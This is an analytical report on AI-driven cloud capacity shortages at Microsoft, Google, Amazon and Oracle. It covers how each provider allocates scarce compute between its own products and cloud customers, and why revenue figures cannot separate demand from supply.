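A bank's database can run without an accelerator, but it needs memory, CPUs and space in a powered building, and AI workloads compete for all three. AI customers also buy ordinary cloud services. On Amazon's October 2026 call, Jassy said running AI models drives spending on basic computing, storage and networking, as 鲍奕龙 reported for the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻.

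AWS's growth suggests that this second effect is large. According to Millward, Amazon's AI business was bringing in more than $25 billion a year by July 2026 and had at least doubled in twelve months. AWS as a whole was bringing in $169 billion a year, about $46 billion more than a year earlier, so AI services accounted for between roughly a quarter and a little over half of the increase. The rest came from services that Amazon does not label as AI, although Jassy attributed part of their growth to AI customers.

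The CPU market looks similar. DIGITIMES's *Agentic AI重塑AI基礎設施* (2026) forecast that AI servers would use 9.8 million of the 48.6 million server CPUs shipped in 2027, or about a fifth. That would be 84% more than in 2026. General-purpose servers would still use 35.3 million, but some of those will run agents too, so the forecast does not fully separate AI demand from other demand.

Providers' own building plans may have made ordinary capacity scarcer. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reports that in October 2025 Microsoft planned to increase its AI capacity by more than 80% in a year and double its total data-centre footprint over two years. Doubling in two years is about 41% a year, so if the two measures are comparable, Microsoft planned to expand its other capacity much more slowly than its AI capacity. On the same earnings call, it described a shortage across all workloads.

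By 2026, the shortage extends beyond AI compute, though AI is still its main cause. The evidence that shortages limit revenue is stronger for AI than for ordinary services. Microsoft said it quickly sold the extra capacity it got out of both its CPUs and its GPUs in April to June 2026, which suggests that a shortage of ordinary computing was limiting Azure's revenue too. But no provider has said how many customers were waiting for ordinary servers.

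### How soon more spending can raise revenue

More spending raises revenue much sooner if a provider is short of chips than if it is short of powered buildings. Buildings also need heavy electrical equipment, which takes a long time to get. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025.

| Input | Wait | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
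| Nvidia AI chips, late 2023 | 8–11 months | 3–4 months by February 2024 | UBS |
| Grid connection for the largest data centres, northern Virginia, 2024 | Up to 7 years | – | Dominion Energy |
| Large power transformers, mid-2025 | About 128 weeks | About 50 weeks in 2021 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Ordinary memory, September 2026 | About 20 weeks | 8 weeks normally | DoNews |
| Server CPUs, September 2026 | 25–30 weeks | 16–20 weeks normally | 199IT |

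The waits for memory and CPUs look short compared with the others, but they are waits for a share of existing output. Increasing total output requires more factory capacity. Intel expects new CPU production in Oregon in the second half of 2027 and in Ireland at the end of that year, according to 金融界's *AI需求推动，英特尔正把部分CPU产能从客户端产品转向数据中心产品* (2026). Until then, a hyperscaler can pay more to get supplies before other buyers and earn revenue sooner, but if all hyperscalers do this, much of the money goes into higher prices.

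PC demand has weakened, partly because AI made memory so expensive. In response, Intel's Oregon plan converts production lines that it had intended for PC chips, which provides some relief.

Microsoft's capital spending seems to be shifting towards processors. Short-lived equipment, mainly CPUs and GPUs, made up about two thirds of this spending in April to June 2026 and about three quarters in July to September, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). This could mean that Microsoft now has buildings to fill and its spending will produce revenue sooner.

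However, Microsoft's July change to its lease accounting, which keeps more new data-centre leases out of capex, could explain the whole increase. Finance leases, mostly for large data-centre sites, made up $5.6 billion of the $41 billion of capex in April to June. Without them, short-lived equipment would already have been about 77% of that quarter's total. Higher memory prices also push the share up.

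A finished building full of chips can still earn nothing if a smaller part is missing. CNBC reported in November 2026 that Microsoft had asked for a networking upgrade to capacity it was renting from IREN, a neocloud, and that this had delayed the start of service for some of that capacity to January or February 2027. IREN blamed suppliers' schedules and a design change by a customer it did not name. It also moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualised AI cloud revenue from the end of 2026 to January 2027, and said it might take until the end of February.

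## How providers divide scarce capacity between customers and their own products

A cloud business can run short of machines even while its parent company is installing thousands of them, because the parent may use them for other purposes. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also need computing capacity for their office assistants, search engines and online shops, and for training new AI models.

### Microsoft's order of priority

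On 28 January 2026 Keith Weiss, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, told Microsoft's executives that investors were concerned because capex was growing faster than they had expected and Azure perhaps a little slower. Hood answered that many investors were linking capex and Azure's growth too directly. According to Microsoft's transcript, she then ranked the priorities she had described in October. Capacity goes first to Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, the company's assistant for programmers, then to research and product development, and the remainder goes to Azure's customers.

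Hood had already mentioned in her prepared remarks that some capex goes to replacing servers and network equipment at the end of their lives. These purchases add little to the capacity that Microsoft can divide between customers and its own products.

Microsoft cannot apply this order of priority to all its capacity. On the same call, Hood said that customers had already contracted for many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying, and that the largest deals covered the chips' entire useful lives. Microsoft cannot easily reclaim those GPUs when demand for Copilot rises. The order probably matters most for unreserved capacity, which is what a bank or a start-up would typically rent.

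She suggested that investors think of Azure's guidance as an "allocated capacity guide". The forecast then depends on both how many new machines arrive and how Microsoft divides them. Suppose Microsoft expects 1,000 new GPUs and plans to give 300 to Copilot, 200 to research and 500 to Azure, and that demand from Azure's customers stays the same throughout. If Copilot turns out to need 360, Azure gets 440, or 12% fewer than planned. If suppliers deliver only 900 and Copilot and research still get their full allocations, Azure gets 400, or 20% fewer than planned.

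Unexpected efficiency gains can also leave more capacity for whoever is allocated it last. Microsoft said it had got 50% more work out of the machines that run OpenAI's models for its Copilots, so the same work would need a third fewer machines. Hood said efficiency gains had let the company move some capacity to Azure and sell it before the quarter ended.

### What "over 40" was worth

Hood gave her partial figure in the same answer, saying that Azure would have grown by "over 40" percent in October to December 2025 if it had received all the GPUs that had come online since July. Azure actually grew by 39% in dollars and 38% in constant currency that quarter.

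Microsoft did not yet publish Azure's quarterly revenue, but its other figures allow an estimate. Azure belongs to a segment called Intelligent Cloud, along with software that customers run on their own servers. The segment took in $32.9 billion, 29% more than a year earlier, so its year-earlier revenue was about $25.5 billion. The server business grew by 2%. Assume that everything in the segment apart from Azure grew at that rate, and call Azure's year-earlier revenue A, in billions of dollars:

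1.39 × A + 1.02 × (25.5 − A) = 32.9

This gives about $18.6 billion for October to December 2024, though rounding in the published percentages could move it by roughly $0.6 billion either way. One percentage point of growth was therefore worth about $0.19 billion in the quarter.

Hood did not say whether "over 40" meant growth in dollars or in constant currency. It was more than one point above the actual figure in dollars, or at least $0.19 billion in revenue, and more than two points above it in constant currency, or at least $0.37 billion. Constant currency has slightly more support, because she had just been talking about Azure's guidance, which Microsoft gives in constant currency. Both amounts are small compared with Azure's revenue of roughly $26 billion that quarter.

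Both amounts are minimums, because Hood said "over 40" percent and gave no maximum. Growth of 45% would have meant another $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion. Most listeners probably took her to mean the low forties, since an executive defending a growth rate has a strong incentive to quote the highest figure she can support.

Microsoft's spending suggests that the effect could have been larger than that. From October to December, the company spent about $25 billion on short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and CPUs, and it spreads the cost of such equipment over six years. If it rented all of this equipment to customers for a full quarter, it would need more than $1 billion in revenue to cover that quarter's share of the cost. That revenue would add more than five points to Azure's growth. However, Azure did receive some of the equipment, and some of it replaced old machines or arrived too late to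 earn a full quarter's rent.

A GPU that went live in mid-December could have earned about two weeks' rent in the quarter Hood was describing, but thirteen weeks' rent in the next. Her figure also leaves out the older GPUs that Copilot and the researchers already had. If Microsoft kept dividing new GPUs the same way, the revenue Azure gave up would have grown each quarter.

In January 2026, however, Azure's growth rate still included GitHub, which Microsoft removed from the definition later that year. GPUs running GitHub Copilot were therefore already contributing some revenue to the figure Hood was discussing. Giving them to other Azure customers would have added less than their full rent to the revenue used to calculate that growth rate.

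Her claim also assumes that enough Azure customers were ready to rent those GPUs at once, which outsiders cannot check. She had a motive to make the claim, since Weiss had pointed out that Microsoft's shares were falling as they spoke. CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings* reported an after-hours drop of about 6%. Still, she was describing a quarter that had ended, and she chose a modest number.

### Google puts research first

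Google puts the first two items on Microsoft's list in the opposite order. On the April 2026 call, Michael Nathanson, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, asked Pichai how the company chose between internal and external projects when it could not supply them all. Pichai said Google starts with what its research division, Google DeepMind, needs to train the most capable models. Search, YouTube and Cloud then get capacity under long-range plans, according to Alphabet's transcript. He made his remark about lost Cloud revenue in the same answer.

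In July, Google's CEO also indicated which cloud customers get priority. He said Google Cloud uses its TPUs and GPUs mainly to run Google's own models for businesses (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). For customers who want bare machines, Google increasingly tries to put TPUs in their data centres or in someone else's, as in a project with the investment firm Blackstone. These deals still use chips, but they don't take up space and power in Google's own data centres.

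Pichai explained Google's priorities most directly in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz for the *Big Technology Podcast*, published on 20 October 2026. Having enough computing for frontier research was "non-negotiable", he said, and the other businesses plan around it (Dominguez, *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours*, 2026). He said this meant Google Cloud was "forgoing short-term revenues", according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). In a fuller account in Chinese, 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, he says that Cloud does this at any given moment. On that account, forgoing revenue is a standing policy and is unlikely to end with the next model.

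Kantrowitz had raised an argument, popular with some investors, that smaller models are good enough for most businesses and Google would do better to rent its TPUs to others. Pichai agreed that companies can build good products on smaller models. But he said that a company that builds frontier models sees new abilities earlier and can prepare for them, and that better models now help build the next ones. Both points are plausible, though neither shows how many TPUs Google should give to research.

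Successful research can also make the shortage worse for a while. Google released Gemini 4 Argon a few weeks before the interview, and the model processed almost 25 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) in its first 72 hours. That was about three times as many as Gemini 3.0 processed in its first 72 hours, and Pichai said Google was short of capacity while serving this demand.

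He did not estimate how much revenue Google gives up or say how much compute goes to research. The best public clue comes from an earlier Morgan Stanley conference, on 3 March 2026, where Anat Ashkenazi said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute that year, or slightly more, would go to Cloud (Alphabet, 2026). Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment* notes that Pichai said the following month that half of Google's capex was going towards Cloud. The two figures are similar, though one measures compute and the other capital spending. Google DeepMind, Search, YouTube and the rest of Google share the other half.

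Ashkenazi also explained how the finance team allocates capacity. It adds up how much each business and the cloud customers want, then estimates the return from each use. Some returns are near and fairly certain, while others are distant, as those from Waymo's self-driving cars were five or ten years ago. The team checks the results often and moves capacity when one area needs more. Every business relies on frontier models, so their return is hard to calculate and their priority is largely a matter of judgement.

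Researchers also get less compute than they want. Google merged its two leading AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023. Demis Hassabis, who runs the combined division, has since said that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects, according to Fortune (2026). In the October interview, Pichai said that some scarcity is good for researchers because it pushes them towards more efficient methods.

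### Amazon and Oracle

Amazon has published no comparable rule, and Jassy has not said whether Alexa, the shopping site or Amazon's own AI models get chips before customers do. There is some evidence that Amazon's own products do not always come first. Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing internal documents, that Amazon's retail business could not get enough GPUs in 2024 and had delayed projects. Amazon responded by pooling the retail arm's GPUs and favouring the projects with the best expected returns. It is unclear from this episode whether the retail arm or AWS has priority when both are short.

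The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz had said on another podcast that Amazon's Jassy described cloud capacity as sold out until 2028. 龙 reports that when this came up in Pichai's October interview, Pichai found it reasonable. He also said that a new customer would find it extremely difficult to get capacity from Google for 2027. Jassy's remark is third-hand, and it concerns how far ahead customers have booked, not whether providers put customers ahead of their own products.

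Amazon also differs in that, although it has its own models, Anthropic, an independent lab in which it has invested, does much of the most advanced work on its chips. Anthropic pays AWS for the machines, so training a frontier model there produces cloud revenue immediately, whereas Google Cloud records no sale when Google DeepMind trains a model on the same number of chips. Growth rates at AWS and Google Cloud can therefore differ even if the two companies devote the same share of their computing to research. Microsoft has both OpenAI as a customer and its own research team.

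Oracle has no frontier lab or mass-market AI assistant, and its own applications use far fewer accelerators than Copilot or Gemini. In-house use therefore cannot explain why Oracle was turning customers away in 2025.

### Cloud revenue and company revenue

Machines that a cloud unit does not get can still earn money for its parent company. The size of the loss therefore depends on whether one counts the cloud unit's revenue, the whole company's revenue today, or what the company will earn over several years.

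The cluster in the earlier example would earn $900 million in a quarter if cloud customers rented all of it. The table shows what happens if Microsoft uses it in other ways. The amounts are invented.

| Use of the cluster | Azure's loss that quarter | Microsoft's loss that quarter | Effect in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving new Copilot subscribers who pay $600 million a quarter | $900 million | $300 million | More revenue if they renew |
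| Serving heavier use by existing Copilot subscribers | $900 million | $900 million | Fewer cancellations |
| Training a new model | $900 million | $900 million | Whatever the model adds to sales |

Microsoft had 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot by the end of 2025. At the list price of $30 a month, they would bring in $1.35 billion a quarter, or somewhat less after discounts, which is several times Azure's minimum loss. People who say that Copilot pays for itself usually have new subscribers in mind, so they can easily overlook the middle row, which covers extra use by existing subscribers. The average user was having twice as many conversations with the assistant as a year earlier. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so the GPUs that served this extra use added almost nothing to sales at the time.

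Microsoft as a whole may therefore have lost nearly as much as Azure did in the short run, or nothing if the new GPUs mostly served new subscribers. Microsoft has not published the split. Even if Azure's minimum loss was also the company's loss, it was less than half a percent of Microsoft's $81.3 billion in total revenue that quarter.

Nadella defended the policy by telling Weiss that Microsoft did not want to "maximize just one business", and that it allocates scarce capacity to build the best set of customer relationships over their lifetime. He also mentioned profit margins. A dollar of Copilot subscriptions may leave more profit than a dollar of rented GPUs, so giving machines to Copilot could lower revenue and still be worthwhile. That is a reasonable way to run a company, but it makes the policy hard to fault, because almost any allocation can seem justified if its benefits are expected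 far enough in the future.

The gap between the cloud unit and the company is wider at Google. Google Cloud brought in $24.8 billion of the company's roughly $120 billion in revenue in April to June 2026, or about a fifth, but was due to get about half of the year's machine-learning compute. Search earned most of its money long before it needed generative AI, so dividing its revenue by the compute it uses would overstate what that compute earns, and the comparison doesn't show that Cloud is a poor use of chips.

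If Google moved a tenth of the other half of its capacity to Cloud, Cloud's share would rise from 50% to 55%, giving it a tenth more than before. If all of Cloud's revenue rose in proportion, that would add about $2.5 billion a quarter. The real gain would be smaller, because Cloud's revenue includes office software and databases, which would not sell better if Google had more TPUs to offer. What Google would lose elsewhere depends on which work it stopped. Taking chips from the ad system would reduce revenue within weeks, but Google would lose very little at first by taking them from the free version of the Gemini app, which carried no advertisements in the spring of 2026.

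Research is the hardest case to assess because its costs come years before any revenue, and outsiders can see only the costs. Alphabet's operating profit in January to March 2026 was $39.7 billion, $5.4 billion less than the combined result of its divisions. The difference includes the shared cost of developing Google's general AI models and other central expenses. It does not show what customers would have paid to rent the machines used for that development.

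Google Cloud may later recover part of the revenue it gives up when Google assigns chips to research, and there is some evidence that earlier research is now increasing its sales. Its revenue from products built on Google's own generative models grew by nearly 800% in the year to January–March 2026, and AI solutions were the largest contributor to Cloud's growth. Google did not publish the amount, and the starting figure may have been very small. But if DeepMind had received fewer TPUs in 2024, Cloud would have had more machines to rent out then and probably fewer AI products to sell in 2026.

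### Is the limit a choice?

Some of this evidence makes the shortage sound self-imposed. Pichai said that Google was forgoing revenue, which implies that it could have earned that revenue. Hood's figure likewise describes growth that Azure would have achieved with machines Microsoft already owned. On this view, Microsoft and Google set their own cloud growth rates, within limits, and blaming suppliers or the power grid for the result is misleading.

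Microsoft had to set an order of priority because it had too few GPUs. With more, it could have served Copilot, its researchers and the waiting Azure customers. Its choice determined which part of the company got less than it needed.

A GPU shortage limits Azure's revenue only if additional GPUs would go to Azure's customers. If Copilot and the research teams each need a fixed number of GPUs and Azure gets the rest, the next GPU goes to Azure, and the shortage limits its revenue even though Microsoft chose to serve Azure last. If the researchers could use any number of GPUs, the next one may go to them as well. Azure's revenue would then stay the same however much capacity Microsoft built, because of Microsoft's decision to put research first.

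Hood's description fits the first case better, since she called Azure's share the remainder and said that capacity freed by efficiency gains had gone to Azure. Google probably falls between the two cases. If it divided additional TPUs as it planned to divide the 2026 supply, about half would go to Cloud. Frontier labs can nearly always use more computing, so Pichai partly decides what DeepMind "needs". His remark about the benefits of scarcity suggests that he does limit DeepMind's computing, but he has not said at what level.

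The shortage probably holds down revenue at Azure and Google Cloud more than it does at Microsoft and Alphabet as a whole. It also makes the cloud units' growth rates harder to interpret. Even if customer demand and Microsoft's total capacity stay the same, Azure's growth can speed up because Copilot became more efficient, or slow down because a research team started a large training run.

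## Why sales figures alone cannot separate demand from supply

Azure's growth rate would be hard to interpret even if Microsoft gave customers every machine it had. A provider cannot rent out more capacity than it has, or more than customers want. In any quarter it therefore sells the smaller of the two amounts:

Q = min(D(p), S)

Q is the quantity sold, D(p) is the quantity customers want at price p, and S is the usable capacity the provider has set aside for them.

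Suppose a provider's sales rise from 100 units to 140. Either of these situations would produce that result:

| | Shortage | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Customers want | 180 | 140 |
| Capacity | 140 | 160 |
| Units sold | 140 | 140 |
| Units idle | 0 | 20 |
| Unmet demand | 40 | 0 |
| Extra sales from 10 more units of capacity | 10 | 0 |

A provider whose sales rise from 100 units to 140 reports 40% growth whether it ran short of capacity or had some to spare. In a shortage, it would have sold 140 units even if customers had wanted 250. With spare capacity, it could have built twice as much and sold no more. An outsider can conclude only that customers wanted at least 140 units and that the provider had at least 140. Both explanations fit the data equally well, which economists call an identification problem, and more sales figures would not solve it.

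Knowing how much capacity was in use would help, but hyperscalers don't publish this figure. If 20 of 160 units were idle, customers as a whole were not short of machines. If customers had rented all 160, demand was at least as large as capacity, but there would be no way to tell how much larger.

Totals can also mislead, because customers need particular machines in particular places. Suppose customers want 90 machines in Virginia, where the provider has 70, and 60 in Ohio, where it has 80. Demand and capacity both total 150, but the provider sells only 130. Its chief executive can truthfully say that customers are waiting, while a quarter of the machines in Ohio are idle.

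### Methods for markets that do not clear

In a textbook market, the price moves until customers want to buy exactly as much as sellers offer. The quantity sold then equals both demand and supply, so an economist can use it to estimate either. *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium* (Jaffee and Fair, 1972) presents four methods for markets where the price does not balance the two, and applies them to housing and mortgages. One method uses statistics to sort periods by whether demand or supply limited sales. The others use prices, on the reasoning that a price tends to rise when customers want more than sellers have.

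*Maximum Likelihood Methods for Models of Markets in Disequilibrium* (Maddala and Nelson, 1974) uses the same housing example. Its basic model does not use price changes. The economist writes one equation for demand and one for supply, each with a random error. If sales were 140, either customers wanted 140 and capacity was larger, or capacity was 140 and customers wanted more. The economist adds the probabilities of the two cases, does the same for every period, and chooses the equations that make the full sales record most likely.

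This works badly if demand and supply depend on the same things. The economist needs something that changes supply without changing demand. In American housing, savings deposits came close to doing this. They funded much of the country's mortgage lending, so when savers withdrew money, lenders had less to lend, but roughly as many families still wanted houses. If housebuilding fell soon afterwards, a lack of credit was probably limiting it.

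Cloud providers also report quarterly, so there are only 15 observations per company from January 2023 to September 2026.

The methods that use prices have a further weakness when prices cannot fully respond to a shortage. Maddala's *Methods of Estimation for Models of Markets with Bounded Price Variation* adapts them to one such case, markets with price ceilings and floors. No law caps the price of cloud computing, but multi-year contracts have a similar effect because many customers pay a price they agreed to long before the quarter began. Prices can also rise without a shortage of cloud capacity, for example because memory has become more expensive.

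### Capacity follows forecasts of demand

Cloud providers build data centres because they expect customers to want the capacity, whereas savers withdraw money for reasons largely unrelated to demand for houses. Nadella told investors in October 2025 that Microsoft was expanding in line with "the demand signals we see", a remark quoted in the City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), a shareholder lawsuit against the company.

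Suppose a provider forecasts demand of 140 units of compute and builds 160 to be safe. If the forecast is right, capacity and revenue rise together, even though no customer had to wait for a machine. So a chart of revenue against capacity would slope upwards with or without a shortage.

Capacity that arrives earlier or later than planned is more informative, provided that the reason is unrelated to customers. Microsoft's results for July to September 2026 seem to offer an example. Late deliveries helped to keep capex below the company's forecast of more than $50 billion, which Bishop reported, so Microsoft evidently had not planned the delay. Azure still grew faster than Microsoft had forecast, which could mean that efficiency gains filled the gap or that Azure had spare capacity.

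Even delays like these may not be independent of demand. IREN's delay happened partly because Microsoft wanted a better network, and a company desperate for capacity might have taken the machines as they were. The explosion that closed an Intel factory in Israel was unrelated to demand for cloud servers, but nobody outside the hyperscalers knows how many servers each of them lost as a result.

Chip production is another candidate for separating supply from demand, because it limits cloud capacity from outside the cloud companies. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, hyperscalers would spend even more if there were enough factories for advanced processors and memory. Those factories depend on decisions chipmakers made years ago, and The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* found that suppliers are investing far less in new capacity than the hyperscalers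 are. But the shortage limits every provider at once, so there is no unaffected company to compare them with. Chipmakers also divide their output partly according to what customers order, so the provider with the strongest demand may get the most chips.

A chip shortage also does not prove that cloud customers want more compute than they can get. Hyperscalers want more chips than are available, but they may want them for customers who are waiting today or for customers they expect in 2028.

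### Short at what price?

The claim that demand exceeds supply is incomplete without a price. Suppose customers want 180 units at today's price of $10, and each $1 increase reduces demand by 10 units. Suppose also that the full cost of a unit, including chips, buildings, power and a normal return for investors, is $16.

| Price | Customers want | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (today's price) | 180 | 140 | 40 units short |
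| $14 (clears the market) | 140 | 140 | No shortage |
| $16 (covers full cost) | 120 | 140 | 20 units idle |

Executives normally use "demand" to mean demand at today's price, and forgone revenue is defined at that price too. In this example, it is 40 units at $10, or $400.

Raising the price to $14 ends the shortage without adding machines and increases revenue from $1,400 to $1,960. A provider with a long waiting list therefore has to explain why it doesn't charge more. It may have good reasons, such as existing contracts, competition, or a wish to keep customers who will spend far more over the next decade.

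At a full cost of $16 per unit, the provider has already built too much. It loses money on every unit it rents out at $10, and adding capacity for the waiting customers would increase the loss. If the full cost were $12, customers would still want 160 units at a price that covered it, and the provider would be right to build 20 more. The waiting list is equally long in both cases, so investors cannot use its length to judge whether building more would be profitable.

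Current prices may well cover costs, at least as accountants measure them. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's profit margin was 36.2% in July to September 2026. But that margin includes office software and depends on how many years Google assumes its chips will last. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was minus $9.1 billion in the same quarter. This is weaker evidence about prices, because a company pays for a data centre up front and rents it out for years.

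In *The AI Compute Demand Story Is A Lie*, the technology writer Ed Zitron estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic account for at least 85% of spending on AI compute. He argues that they can afford it only because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in them, which would mean that these three companies are funding their own sales.

Zitron blames the capacity shortage on how long data centres take to build and on two customers whose demand he considers artificial. He questions whether demand would survive if those customers had to cover their own costs, but he does not dispute that capacity is short at today's prices.

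The investments are also smaller than the purchases. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, while Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). Even if Anthropic spent all of Amazon's investment on Amazon's cloud, that would cover less than a third of the commitment. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Amazon also receives shares in return, so its investment amounts to a discount only if the shares turn out to be worth less than it paid.

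### How far to trust the executives

Without a clean statistical test, any conclusion depends heavily on whether we believe the people who can see the waiting lists. They have a motive to talk about shortages, and outsiders can check little of what they say.

A false statement about present demand could still be expensive, because the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* gives legal protection to forecasts but not to claims about present demand. An investor who sued would have to prove that the claim was false and that the executive knew this or was reckless. But if the case got far enough, a court could order the company to hand over its internal records of capacity and orders.

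Investors have previously won an important ruling over a company's claims about demand. In late 2000 and early 2001 Tellabs, a maker of fibre-optic network equipment, assured investors that customers wanted its main products. According to Courthouse News, it had sent customers tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment they had not ordered. Its share price fell from a peak of $67 to just under $16. In January 2008 a federal appeals court let the investors' lawsuit go ahead and found it "exceedingly unlikely" that the chief executive had not known about the problems. Georgiou and Daley (2008), lawyers at a firm that represented investors, stressed the weight the court gave to the products' importance to the company. The same reasoning would apply to a chief executive who misdescribed demand for Azure or AWS.

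But Tellabs was claiming sales that did not exist, and this became clear when customers returned the goods and revenue collapsed. A provider that exaggerates its waiting list will not have goods returned, and if demand later weakens, it can say that the shortage has ended.

A pension fund from St. Clair Shores, Michigan, sued Microsoft in June 2026 for failing to disclose that it needed to divert GPUs and CPUs from Azure's customers to Copilot and research. The fund assumes that Azure's customers wanted that capacity, and does not accuse Microsoft of inventing demand. In January 2026, another investor accused CoreWeave of promising more data-centre capacity than it could deliver (*CoreWeave Overhyped AI Computing Capacity After IPO, Suit Says*, from Bloomberg Law).

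These cases are weak evidence that the shortage is real. Lawyers choose the accusation they think they can support, and shareholders commonly sue after an unexpected fall in the share price, as Reuters notes in *Microsoft sued by shareholders over expenses cloud business AI*. The Microsoft case is also at an early stage. The court appointed the lead law firm only in September 2026, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re Microsoft Corporation Securities Litigation* (2026).

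The pension fund's complaint contains one useful piece of evidence from outside the earnings calls that Microsoft's own researchers were short of machines. It quotes a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft was rationing server time for training its own models to keep capacity available for OpenAI and other Azure customers. This seems inconsistent with the order of priority Hood had described less than a week earlier, in which research came before Azure.

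Admitting a shortage also carries a commercial risk, because it gives customers a reason to try a competitor. Few chief executives would want to say they were "waving off customers", as Oracle's Safra Catz did in a remark quoted in Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity*. The risk is smaller when every competitor is short of capacity too, and NBR's *AI hyperscalers' architecture of scarcity* described all the hyperscalers reporting on the same day in the same tone of scarcity.

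An executive can truthfully say that demand exceeds supply even when the effect on revenue is small, because a large provider will nearly always have some customer waiting for some kind of machine in some region. Such statements are probably a bigger problem than outright lies. It is reasonable to believe that these companies had unmet demand, but much less reasonable to infer its size from their statements.

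### Do investors reward the explanation?

Share prices after recent results suggest that investors do not accept every claim of a shortage. If they did, executives would have a strong incentive to claim one.

On 28 October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11% in after-hours trading, although Google Cloud's revenue had doubled. Amazon's shares fell by 5% the next day despite AWS's fast growth. Microsoft's shares rose, as they had in July (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth*, 2026), but they had fallen sharply in January.

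| Company and date of results | Cloud growth | Share price | Other news | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 28 January 2026 | 39% | Down 10% the next day | Capex above analysts' forecasts; disappointing Copilot sales | City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System; Reuters |
| Microsoft, 29 July 2026 | 43% | Up 9% | Steady capex | SiliconANGLE |
| Alphabet, 28 October 2026 | 103% | Down more than 11% after hours | Capex more than doubled; slower growth in Search | Gerut |
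| Microsoft, 28 October 2026 | 48% | Up about 4% after hours | Capex below its own forecast | Wheatley; Bishop |
| Amazon, 29 October 2026 | 39% | Down 5% after hours | Weak advertising and profit forecast; negative free cash flow | Herrera |

Microsoft's shares rose both times its spending was steady or lower than planned, but five results are too few to establish a pattern, and other news also moved the prices. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, thought Google Cloud had done its job and wrote of Alphabet, "The problem is everything else". The analyst Luke Lango blamed the cost of the expansion, calling it a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a lack of demand. His distinction is close to the one between demand at today's price and demand at full cost.

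Investors dislike spending, which gives executives a reason not to invent a shortage, because analysts will ask how much more the company needs to spend to end it. But once the company has committed the money, that dislike gives executives more reason to stress the shortage. The spending itself is more persuasive evidence than the share prices. Alphabet expects capex of $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, and its managers would be unlikely to plan this unless they believed customers would come. These plans are evidence of the demand managers expect, but they don't show how many customers are waiting now.

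### Research on companies' explanations

Accounting research gives some grounds for suspicion about how managers explain their results. Chen (2012), in a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, found that managers speaking to analysts and investors tend to credit themselves for good results and blame outside factors for bad ones. Gong, Hao and Wang, in *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?*, found that poorly performing companies also tend to blame outside factors in their annual reports.

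An explanation can serve a manager's interests and still be true. *Are Seemingly Self-Serving Attributions in Earnings Press Releases Plausible?* (Kimbrough and Wang, 2014) found that when a company blamed outside factors for disappointing earnings, its share price fell less if more of its industry also had bad news, and if its earnings usually moved with the industry's. Investors apparently check an excuse against how similar companies are doing. In Accounting Today's *Investors prove wise at judging self-serving earnings explanations*, the two researchers explained that managers sometimes offer implausible excuses anyway because they think some investors might believe them.

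Investors also learn about other companies from these explanations. Koo, Wu and Yeung found in *Earnings Attribution and Information Transfers* that when a company attributes the news in its earnings forecast to an industry-wide trend, its competitors' share prices tend to move in the same direction.

The hyperscalers' claims pass the industry test, since all four have reported shortages. The test is weaker here than usual, because all four are also spending heavily and have the same motive to report a shortage. Kimbrough also recommends that managers back up their explanations with as many verifiable details as they can, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2014), where he teaches. The four companies have mostly not done this, and Hood's "over 40" percent is the closest any of them has come to a verifiable detail.

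Most of the claims also differ from the excuses in these studies because they came with good results. An executive whose cloud business has just grown by 48% does not need an excuse for slow growth, though she may still need one for her capex. Hood's explanation in January 2026 fits the pattern in the studies much better, since Azure's growth had slowed and Microsoft's shares were falling, so it deserves more scepticism than her similar remarks in October 2026.

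### What a real shortage would predict

A shortage that limits revenue should have effects that outsiders can observe, and they should differ from the effects of growth without a shortage.

| Evidence | If a shortage limits cloud revenue | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Customers get more capacity than planned | They rent it within weeks, and revenue beats the forecast | Machines stand idle, and revenue barely changes |
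| Customers get less capacity than planned | Revenue falls short, unless efficiency gains fill the gap | Spare machines cover the demand |
| Rental prices | They hold or rise, even for older chips, and discounts shrink | They fall as new machines arrive, and discounts grow |
| Backlog | Customers accept later start dates, and backlog becomes revenue as sites open | Customers delay or renegotiate, and sites open without a matching rise in revenue |

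The first two rows refer to capacity that customers actually get, not to machines that a provider keeps for its own use.

Each kind of evidence can mislead on its own. Expensive memory can raise rental prices even when no customer is waiting, and customers who place the same order with several providers can inflate the backlog. But expensive memory would not make customers rent unexpected capacity as soon as it appeared, and duplicate orders would not keep the rental price of a four-year-old chip from falling.

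## Whether revenue rises when capacity arrives

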